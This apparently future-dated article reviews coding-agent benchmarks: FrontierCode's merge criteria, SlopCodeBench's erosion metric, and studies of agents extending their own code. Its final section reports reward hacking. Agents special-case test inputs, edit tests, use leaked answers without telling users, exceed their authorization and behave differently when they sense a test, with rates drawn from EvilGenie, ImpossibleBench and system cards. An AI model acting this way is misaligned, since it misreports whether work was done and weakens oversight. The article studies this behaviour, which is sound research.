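### How FrontierCode defines mergeable code

Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin, asked maintainers to write down in advance what they would require before merging a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version of the resulting benchmark, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 developers from these projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The agent gets a short description of the task and the project's guidelines for testing, formatting and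 style.

For each task, a maintainer lists criteria and decides which are blockers, meaning that they would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. Blockers cover correctness but can also cover performance or how much of the code a patch touches. Other criteria, such as readability, usually only affect the score. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

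where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and xᵢ is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. If the blockers carry 6 of 10 points, a patch that meets all of them and half of the rest scores 80%. A patch that meets everything except one blocker scores nothing.

The graders use a different method for each kind of criterion:

- Ordinary tests check behavior. Where many solutions are possible, a language model first adjusts the names in the tests, or in the program, so that they fit the agent's code.
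- To check the agent's own tests, the graders run them on the original code, where they have to fail. A test that passes on the broken program hasn't captured the problem.
- Scope checks limit which files a patch may change and how many lines it may add.
- A language model reads the patch and judges qualities such as readability and fit with the project's patterns.

One task shows a design fault that ordinary tests can't find. The agent has to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function, LOG_WARNING(), which prints to the standard error stream (the channel programs use for error messages). Some warnings have several lines, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING() to write to a file, the first line of each multi-line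 warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker.

This is a small version of Parnas's advice to hide a decision in one place. The agent's task description included the requirement that all warnings go through the function, so missing project knowledge is a poor explanation for the mistake. This is only one mistake, though, by a model from the first half of 2026.

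### Current scores and Cognition's interest in them

In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version from October, with tasks from 55% more repositories and 43% more blockers. Compared with version 1.1, its reference solutions change 67% more files on average. The results for both versions were:

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | 2.0 score as a share of 1.1 score |
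|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 52% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 40% |

These scores are lower bounds on merge rates. No patch can score more than 100%, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts must have met every blocker, and the share is higher if any of those patches lost points for lesser faults. For example, if the patches that met every blocker averaged 76%, about 60% of its attempts would be mergeable by the maintainers' definition.

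The gap between the two leaders and the rest is much wider in version 2.0. The reason may be what Cognition calls thoroughness, which covers requirements that nobody stated but that an agent can infer from the task and the code. If a bug report describes a fault in one part of a program and the same fault exists in a closely related part, a thorough agent fixes both. The agent that guarded only one of the ways to delete a running build in Jenkins would fail a thoroughness criterion of this kind. The results suggest that the strongest agents now find such cases considerably more often than the others, but the published scores combine thoroughness with everything else they measure.

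Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it trains its own models for software engineering, including SWE-1.6. SWE-2 in the table is apparently that model's successor. The company keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists the scores but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so it doesn't confirm them. The models also ran in different harnesses, including Cognition's Devin.

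The results don't look like an advertisement. SWE-2 fell from third on version 1.1 to sixth on 2.0, with less than half its earlier score. It might have been tuned to the kind of task in the older version, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 lost an even larger proportion of their scores. The company's choice of what to measure could still be biased in a subtler way. Even if it grades every model fairly, a company that sells an agent gains from a benchmark that rewards the qualities it has worked on.

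Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than earlier benchmarks, but they describe the figure in two ways. In one place it is the reduction in wrong solutions accepted, compared with SWE-bench Pro. In another it also includes valid solutions rejected, and the comparison is with leading benchmarks in general. Their procedure is more convincing than the number. Each author first tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and loosens the criteria if that solution fails.

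### Architecture or agreement with a reference

Both benchmarks could reward agents for writing what one expert happened to write. Senior SWE-Bench's judges compare each patch with an expert's solution. FrontierCode's maintainers don't require a match, but their scope limits reflect an idea of how large the change should be.

In the online shop example, if the expert had written patch A, with its three separate discounts, a judge might mark down patch B's shared function as a larger change than necessary. In FrontierCode, B could score 0 if it touched a file outside the permitted scope, however much work it would save later. Senior SWE-Bench sets a low threshold, and FrontierCode requires its authors to try a different valid solution. Both precautions make such results less likely, but neither helps if the expert didn't think of B.

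Agreeing with the existing code differs from agreeing with the reference. A patch that uses the project's own libraries and patterns keeps the design consistent, and failing to do this is what Perry and Wolf call drift. The codebase practice gate is therefore a reasonable test of whether agents preserve a design. It is a much weaker test of whether they can choose one, because the project's developers had already made most of the important choices.

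FrontierCode 2.0's standard is evidently stricter than what maintainers accept in practice. Cognition says that in 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, often because its reviews had found subtle faults in the original. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in code that the project had already merged. A score of 45.5% therefore doesn't mean that human contributors would do better. Lu and colleagues had researchers solve some of the tasks to check that the instructions were clear and the grading fair, but published no score for the researchers.

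Failures on Snorkel AI's individual tasks are hard to interpret. The leading agents it tested produced no tasteful solution to 32 of the 50 public tasks. Among the restructuring tasks, they succeeded in 78% of attempts to move the login checks in the code-hosting program Gitea, but in no attempt to reorganize how the document manager paperless-ngx handles background tasks. The published rates don't separate three possible explanations: the paperless-ngx task may need judgment that agents lack, the gates may accept too few designs, or the agents' code may not have worked.

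Researchers could check the scores directly by comparing them with the effort that later changes take. They could collect working patches that passed the taste gates and working patches that failed them, then have programmers make the next change from the project's real history on top of each. If the patches with better scores saved no effort, the gates would be measuring preference. Neither benchmark comes with such a comparison.

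### How far to trust the graders

Human reviewers are an imperfect standard for AI graders, since METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the fixes their own projects had accepted. Still, AI graders often disagree with experts. The panel used by Yu and colleagues did so in about a fifth of cases. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the agents and the engineers agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases, and the engineers were more than twice as likely as the agents to name thin tests as a task's main fault. Ehrenberg says Snorkel AI's judges agree well with human experts and that the panel is more consistent than the single judge was, but gives no figures for either claim.

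FrontierCode 2.0 and the latest Senior SWE-Bench results rank the six models they share in the same order, except that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon, which are close together on both, change places. Different people wrote the two benchmarks' tasks and criteria, so the rankings are unlikely to come from the quirks of one judge. But the agreement doesn't confirm that either benchmark measures design reliably. Senior SWE-Bench's basic solve rate puts the six models in the same order as its tasteful rate, so the agreement could come entirely from how often their code works.

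Small grading errors also add up when a patch must pass several gates. If each of Senior SWE-Bench's four quality gates wrongly rejected 5% of well-designed patches, independently of the others, only about 81% of those patches (0.95⁴) would pass all four. At an error rate of 10%, about 66% would pass, which is close to the best models' current scores. With gates that inaccurate, the best models could get those scores even if nearly all their patches were well designed.

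The real error rates may be much lower, particularly with such a lenient threshold. Snorkel AI could measure them as METR did, by running the gates on working patches from human contributors that maintainers had already accepted. Without that baseline, we can't tell how many of the 36% of Opus 5.5's working solutions that fail the quality gates are badly designed and how many were graded wrongly.

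## Does an agent's design survive changing requirements?

A judge's quality score for a single change depends on a guess about which code will be easy to extend later. SlopCodeBench, the source of the code search example, makes the agent extend its own code.

### How SlopCodeBench works

The benchmark has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints, with three to eight checkpoints per problem. Orlanski and colleagues wrote the problems by hand and dropped any that did not test design decisions or that leading agents could solve in one go. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty directory. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and the files it left behind. Each checkpoint starts a new session without the earlier conversation, so the agent can learn about its past decisions only from the code and any notes it left.

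The specifications describe only what a user of the program sees, such as its commands, inputs and outputs. They don't name any functions, files or classes, so the agent has to choose the structure itself. It never sees the tests or their results. The baseline prompt is a request for a program that fully solves the specification, and it also contains the sentence, "That is all you need to do."

Each checkpoint has core tests for behavior that the specification states or shows, more exhaustive functionality tests, and error tests for cases such as invalid input. From the second checkpoint on, it also has regression tests, which repeat all the tests from earlier checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues report three solve rates:

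- The core rate is the share of checkpoints at which the program passes all the core tests.
- The isolated rate requires it to pass every test except the regression tests.
- The strict rate requires it to pass everything.

The strict rate is harsh because an agent that makes a mistake at the second checkpoint and never fixes it also fails every later checkpoint.

### Code search from the first checkpoint to the last

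At the first checkpoint, the code search tool only has to handle Python. It takes a directory and a list of rules, and for each match it prints the rule, the file, the position and the matching text. A rule is either exact text or a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different pieces of text. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and lets each rule list the languages it applies to.

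The third checkpoint adds a kind of rule that is a code pattern with placeholders. A placeholder such as $X stands for any single piece of code, and if it appears twice, both places must match the same text, so "$X == $X" finds places where a program compares something with itself. To match these patterns, the tool has to parse each file into a tree of expressions and search the tree. It also has to report what each placeholder matched.

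At the fourth checkpoint, rules can select parts of the tree directly, and the tool can rewrite the code it finds, so it must handle conflicting rewrites. The fifth checkpoint adds Go, Rust and Java.

A parser interface helps whenever the programmer adds a language. The third and fourth checkpoints depend on a separate decision about whether all kinds of rules return their matches in a common form. If they do, the programmer can add a new kind without changing the others.

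In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski compared how three agents handled the third checkpoint in an earlier, 20-problem version of the benchmark. GPT-5.2-Codex added the tree search to an existing function, which grew to more than 140 lines, and made two more copies of the code that builds a match record. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made the old function skip the new rules and handled them elsewhere, so a change to the output format would require edits in four places. Claude Opus 4.5 put the tree search in its own class and called it from a single new branch. Orlanski considers that structure correct, although the program re-parsed every pattern for each file.

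Opus 4.5 did worse on another problem, a tool that analyzes digital circuits. At the third checkpoint, the agent wrote a function to read numbers such as 0b101. The fourth checkpoint required support for numbers with unknown digits, so the agent copied the function and changed a few lines. It left both versions unchanged through the eighth checkpoint while adding more than 4,500 lines around them. These models are about a year old, but the examples show what the benchmark is designed to detect.

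### Measuring structural erosion

Orlanski and colleagues measure how far a program's complexity has piled up in a few functions. The calculation starts with cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function. It equals the number of points where the code can branch, such as an "if" or a loop, plus one. The other ingredient is the number of source lines of code (SLOC), which leaves out blank lines and comments. Each function f has a complexity mass:

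mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

The square root makes length count for less than branching. Erosion is then the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10:

Erosion = (sum of mass(f) over functions with CC(f) > 10) / (sum of mass(f) over all functions)

Suppose a program has three functions:

| Function | CC | SLOC | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| B | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
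| C | 8 | 25 | 8 × 5 = 40 |

Only B has a CC above 10, so erosion is 200/260, or about 0.77.

Suppose a programmer cuts B into three functions of 36 lines each. Each of the first two ends by calling the next and passing it all its variables. B's 19 branching points are split 6, 6 and 7, so the new functions have CC values of 7, 7 and 8 and masses of 42, 42 and 48. No function in the program now has a CC above 10, so erosion drops from 0.77 to zero. But the program still makes the same 19 decisions in the same order, and anyone who wants to change it has to follow them through three functions instead of one.

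Erosion can also miss a bad design entirely. In the online shop, patch A's three separate discounts could each sit in a short, simple function, so the program's erosion would be zero. The measure detects the common habit of adding branch after branch to the same function, but it doesn't show whether the program has the right parts. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026), a study of two architectures under repeated changes by agents, the erosion scores went in the opposite direction from the main structural comparison.

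The benchmark's second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. It would count some of the copied code in patch A.

### Solve rates and erosion

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none solved a single problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict rate, at 14.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest core rate, at 67.3%. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the start to 23.7 at the end.

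In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line program for managing resources. Over eight checkpoints, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. The last version read seven options by hand. Instead of writing a shared function, the agent gave each option two nearly identical branches, one for each way of typing it, such as "--role admin" and "--role=admin".

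The average cost of a checkpoint also more than doubled over the course of a problem. The local-correctness view predicts this increase, but much of it may come from program size alone. The cost of the next checkpoint has a correlation of 0.50 with the number of lines in the program, but only 0.17 with erosion.

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard included these results in November 2026:

| Model and reasoning effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
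|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.559 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.701 | $1.33 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.494 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.658 | $3.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.700 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.467 | $7.91 |
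| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.495 | $4.17 |

Prompts have a large effect on erosion, but the leaderboard doesn't list them. The paper's figures identify them for the older models. For example, GPT-5.5's run used the baseline prompt, while the lowest of GPT-5.4's three erosion scores on the leaderboard, 0.280, comes from a prompt that asks for cleaner code. The newer models have only one run at each effort level, most likely with the baseline prompt.

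If so, strict rates have barely moved since GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra leads by 32 checkpoints to 29, a difference that could easily be chance. Core rates have improved more, from 131 checkpoints for GPT-5.5 to 145 for Opus 5.5 at medium effort. The newer models implement more of the behavior that the specifications plainly describe, but nearly as many of their programs have at least one fault as before.

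Erosion has not improved steadily either. With the baseline prompt, it fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but it is higher for the later OpenAI models in the table. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both spread complexity more evenly at extra high effort than at medium effort. Astra's strict rate also rose slightly, while Opus 5.5's fell.

### Comparison with human repositories

To find out what scores are normal, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits from each project's history, 13,667 in total. The latest versions averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents' programs averaged 0.68 and 0.44. Erosion was no lower in popular projects than in obscure ones.

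The agents' code also got worse faster. Its erosion rose by 0.026 per checkpoint, compared with a median of 0.005 per sampled commit in the human projects. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the human projects with a measurable trend.

However, the people and agents were doing different jobs. Each checkpoint adds new requirements to a small program that has been extended at most seven times. A repository may have developed over many years, and one badly edited function hardly affects the average in a large codebase. Even good engineers might produce quite eroded code if they had a few hours to build a small command-line tool and were asked only for working features. The benchmark can't rule this out because it has no programs that people wrote from the same specifications.

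The averages also include weak models. GPT-5.5's erosion of 0.49 is a little above that of two respected human projects, the machine learning library Transformers (0.47) and the scientific library SciPy (0.44). At extra high effort, GPT-6 Astra's verbosity (0.158) is below the human average.

### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three models. In the "anti-slop" prompt, they told the agent to keep functions small and focused, and to avoid things like heavy nesting, needless checks and trivial wrappers. In the "plan-first" prompt, they asked it to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor.

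| Model | Prompt | Strict rate | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Baseline | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | Baseline | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Baseline | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
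| GPT-5.3-Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Both prompts lowered erosion and verbosity for every model. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 had less erosion than the average human repository. Much of the gap between agents and people therefore comes from the baseline prompt, which specifies only a working program.

The prompts mostly improved the code's initial quality. Quality then usually declined about as fast as it did without them, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt was the exception, and its code was better at the end than at the start. The prompts also made each checkpoint about 12% more expensive and did not raise any model's strict rate. GPT-5.5 fell from 29 strict solves to 18 with the anti-slop prompt.

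Repeated feedback can stop the decline, at least as measured by the erosion score. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four smaller models on 35 of the 36 problems. Each time an agent changed code, a program listed the changed functions with a CC above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. A control group got the same general advice just as often, but no measurements.

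| Model | Erosion with advice only | Change when the agent also saw complexity scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 |

With the scores, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, even though agents started each one with no memory of the last. Repeating the advice was enough to lower Haiku 5.5's erosion by 0.383 before it received any measurements.

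The agents achieved much of this by splitting functions, as in the example with B. Chapados and colleagues repeated the measurement as if every function called from only one place were still part of its caller. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained. But the number of branches in those models' programs also fell by roughly 15%. In a manual review of 20 large reductions, including some from another benchmark, 17 had divided the code into parts with a clear purpose. So the near-zero scores overstate the improvement, but the code did become somewhat simpler.

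The missing-knowledge view is a poor explanation for the oversized functions. The only reasons the agents could have been missing were those behind their own earlier decisions, which the baseline prompt doesn't ask them to write down. Feedback kept erosion low without restoring those reasons. Forgotten reasons could still explain why an agent breaks a less visible boundary in its own design. Running the same problems with and without a required decision record would test this.

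### Benchmarks that start from human code

Three other benchmarks test longer development on real projects, where people have already chosen the structure:

| Benchmark | Code at the start | Whether the agent builds on its own earlier changes | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | An empty directory | Yes, for three to eight checkpoints | Passing all tests so far, with separate scores for erosion and verbosity |
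| SWE-Milestone | A human project | Yes, through a series of milestones | Adding the new features without breaking old behavior |
| SWE-CI | A human project | Yes, from commit to commit | Passing every test selected so far |
| SWE-EVO | A human project at one release | No, each task is a single step to the next release | Passing the new release's tests without breaking old behavior |

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-Milestone*, which first appeared as *EvoClaw*, by having an AI agent sort the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones. Each is a group of commits with a common purpose, averaging 570 lines. The milestones depend on one another, so a mistake in one can make later ones fail. The score combines how much of the new behavior works with how much of the old behavior survives.

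The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.0%, while leading models score above 80% on isolated tasks. No model fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones. As the projects went on, agents kept adding working features at a steady rate, but they stopped getting better at avoiding breaking old ones. Faults accumulated faster than the agents fixed them, and progress eventually stalled. The models date from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

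SWE-CI follows the order of a project's real commits, which average about 60 lines. Deng and colleagues describe two agents that work together and have access to the real tests. Orlanski and colleagues object that information taken from tests can reveal parts of a design. SWE-CI results are therefore better evidence about whether agents can keep a project working than about whether they can choose its structure.

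*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, requires the agent to make all the changes for a project's next version at once, so the agent never has to extend its own finished work. The benchmark has 48 tasks from seven Python projects, and the agent works from the release notes for the next version. The human solutions change an average of 21 files. The resolved rate is the share of tasks in which every test passes. The fix rate gives partial credit for the share of failing tests that the agent fixes, but falls to zero if the agent breaks anything that worked before.

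The best model in that paper, GPT-5.4, resolved 25%. Chapados and colleagues ran newer small models on 35 of the tasks. Given only general advice about code quality, these models resolved between 18.6% (GLM-5.3 Flash) and 31.4% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The tasks and harness differ, so these figures don't give an exact rate of progress, but they suggest that small models now perform roughly as well as the largest ones did some months ago and still fail most of these tasks.

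SWE-EVO tests whether an agent can coordinate a large change within an existing design. SWE-Milestone and SWE-CI also test whether the project keeps working after many such changes. Only SlopCodeBench tests how well the agent's own design handles changing requirements.

### Poor design or missed edge cases

An agent can fail a strict test without having designed anything badly, so a strict rate near 16% does not by itself show that agents' designs collapse under new requirements. Suppose a checkpoint has 40 hidden tests and an agent has a 97% chance of passing each, independently of the others. It passes all 40 only about 30% of the time (0.97⁴⁰). Overlooking one rare input is enough to fail the checkpoint, and also every later checkpoint that repeats the same test as a regression test.

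Most failures start this way. At the first checkpoint, when there is no earlier design to get in the way, agents passed the core tests 64.6% of the time but all the tests only about 26%. In another post, Orlanski traced two problems checkpoint by checkpoint for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The two agents differed mostly where data enters or leaves the program, such as in checking input and writing output. Once an agent made a wrong assumption there, every later checkpoint built on it.

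Design could still explain some of the later decline. By the last checkpoint, the core rate had fallen to 35.5% and the share of programs that passed all the new tests to about 7%. Core tests cover behavior that the specification states or shows, so overlooked edge cases are a less convincing explanation for failures on them. But the later requirements may just be harder. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to ask agents to add the same late requirement to a well-designed program.

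Erosion has almost no correlation with passing the next checkpoint (−0.02, compared with −0.21 for the number of lines). The experiment by Chapados and colleagues is stronger evidence because it changed erosion directly. Complexity scores removed nearly all of the erosion, but the share of final tests passed rose by only 0.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +1.8). Either these failures have little to do with structure, or erosion measures the wrong aspect of it.

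Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, came closer to testing design directly. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent carried out the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own earlier work. The task, the model and the hidden tests stayed the same, so only the inherited code differed. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

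| Inherited agent code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

An agent succeeded if its code passed the new tests and all the earlier ones. Overall, the agents did much worse when they started from their own code than from the developers' code. But two-thirds of the time, their own code already failed an earlier test, and they almost never fixed the fault. They also completed the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often in those cases. When their own code passed all the earlier tests, they did about as well as they did from the developers' code. On tasks they completed from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens when starting from their own code.

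Pan and colleagues conclude that agents mainly leave behind faults, not code that is hard to extend. This fits SWE-Milestone, where unrepaired faults also stopped progress. Their conclusion counts against the strong form of the local-correctness view, under which even working agent code should make the next change harder.

Some design faults did matter. In a project that interprets schedules, an agent had to make the code work with a newer version of Python. The developer had defined the replacement for an old function once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that the current task used. On a later task, the agent succeeded when it started from the developer's version but failed when it started from its own. This is the same mistake as patch A in the online shop, but in a real project.

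The study could have missed more cases like this for two reasons. The typical human change was only 17 lines, and one or two changes of that size can do little damage to an established structure. Also, when an agent's earlier work passed every test, the agent had probably understood the code well, so its design may have been better than usual too.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reaches a less favorable conclusion. Across several leading models and benchmarks, agents did worse on later tasks when building on agent code than on human code. Complexity and verbosity did not fully explain the gap, which often came from subtler differences in how the code behaved. The two studies may agree more than their conclusions suggest, because an agent's patch can pass the existing tests but contain a slight fault that stays hidden until a later task depends on it.

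All these experiments are also short. Opus 4.5's version of the circuit tool, one of SlopCodeBench's longest problems, reached about 5,200 lines. The agents that wrote the C compiler began to break existing features regularly only near the end of a 100,000-line project. Chapados and colleagues expect structure to matter more as programs grow. They propose a benchmark with long sequences of unseen change requests that records how much effort each change takes and whether it works, for code written with and without feedback on quality.

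## What test cheating shows about judgment

Most of the experiments on extending code count a change as a success if it passes the tests. Agents sometimes pass tests without doing the work, for example by looking up the answer or writing code that recognizes the test inputs. Researchers call this reward hacking. It makes pass rates harder to interpret, and it may show whether agents consider what a test is for.

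### Three ways to pass the same tests

Suppose the online shop charges $4 per kilogram for delivery, with the weight rounded up to a whole kilogram. The function that calculates the charge mistakenly rounds down, so a 2.5 kg parcel costs $8 to deliver instead of $12. An agent has to fix the function and can see tests for parcels of 1 kg, 2.5 kg and 3.5 kg.

An honest but narrow fix rounds the weight up, which makes the function correct for every weight. But the invoice page has its own copy of the calculation, which still rounds down, and the agent never looked for other copies.

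An overfitted version rounds to the nearest kilogram, with halves rounded up. It prices all three test parcels correctly but still charges $8 for a 2.2 kg parcel that should cost $12.

A cheating agent keeps the faulty calculation and adds special cases that return the expected prices for the two failing parcels. This version also charges $8 for a 2.2 kg parcel.

The last two versions would both fail a hidden test at 2.2 kg, so the result wouldn't distinguish them. The agent that rounded to the nearest kilogram may have misread the task, but the agent that special-cased two weights can hardly have thought it had fixed the function. To measure cheating, researchers need evidence of how an agent arrived at its code, or a task whose tests no honest solution can pass.

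### How researchers detect cheating

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026; first published November 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether a coding agent cheats when cheating is easy. The researchers took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and gave the agent a folder containing some of the tests and the script that runs them. The agent could edit any file. The researchers held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent. They flagged code that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, any edit to the test files, and any solution that a language model judged suspicious. A person then reviewed the flagged cases.

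In nine of the problems, the tests themselves were faulty, because they rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The results for the three companies' own coding agents were:

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *145 problems with sound tests* | | | |
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
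| Partial solution that fits many tests | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Stored answers or altered tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| *9 problems with faulty tests* | | | |
| Stored answers | 4 problems | 3 problems | 2 problems |

The partial solutions resemble the overfitted delivery function. Three of Sonnet 4's partial solutions also passed the hidden tests, because those tests covered too few kinds of input. Some honest solutions failed a hidden test because they were slow or missed one unusual case. Hidden tests are therefore an unreliable way to detect cheating, and the language-model judges did better on these short programs.

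A month earlier, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) had removed the need for a judge. It altered tests from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that they contradicted the specification. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong answer, as if the shop's test expected $13 for the 2.5 kg parcel. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different answers to the same input. The prompt told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had cheated.

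GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others used several methods, such as recognizing the test inputs. Gabor and colleagues object that correcting a wrong test is arguably what a user would want, even though the instructions forbade it. The benchmark also can't measure how often agents cheat when they could succeed honestly.

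### Rates in 2026 models

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports the most recent figures on impossible tasks, from three current Claude models run on the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). The weakest and strongest of the three models rarely cheated, so the rate doesn't simply rise or fall with ability. All the passes came on one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43%, and every pass relied on a special case in the code. Ghosh gave the agents different tools and fewer attempts than the 2025 study did, so the two studies' rates can't be read as a trend.

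In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged cheating, according to the model's *System Card* (2026) as summarized in *Reward Hacking*. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% and 37.5% of the time, respectively. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported successful cheating during training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. When an answer had leaked into its coding environment, Mythos 5.1 was about as likely as earlier models to use it without telling the user, though significantly less likely than Opus 5.

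OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a related test of whether a model exceeds its authorization when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Models may recognize that they are being tested, which is one reason for caution. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts in an internal audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that this awareness had shaped one of the model's choices, and criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how it changed the model's behavior. Test awareness does not necessarily make a model more honest. Snorkel AI (2026) found signs of it in 49% of Claude Fable 5's trials on Senior SWE-Bench,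 and these signs tended to accompany searches for leaked solutions.

### Unearned passes on public benchmarks

Cheating also occurs on ordinary benchmarks that nobody designed as traps. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. Language models read the record of each attempt and sorted it into one of three groups:

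- A legitimate pass solves the intended task.
- An unearned pass doesn't, but there is too little evidence that the agent exploited the test. In one case, an agent wrote all seven of the tests a user had requested but put them in a new file instead of the required one.
- A violation is an unearned pass with evidence of a specific shortcut, of a deliberate choice to use it, and of an effect on the grade.

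On SWE-bench Pro, violations rose steeply and then fell:

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

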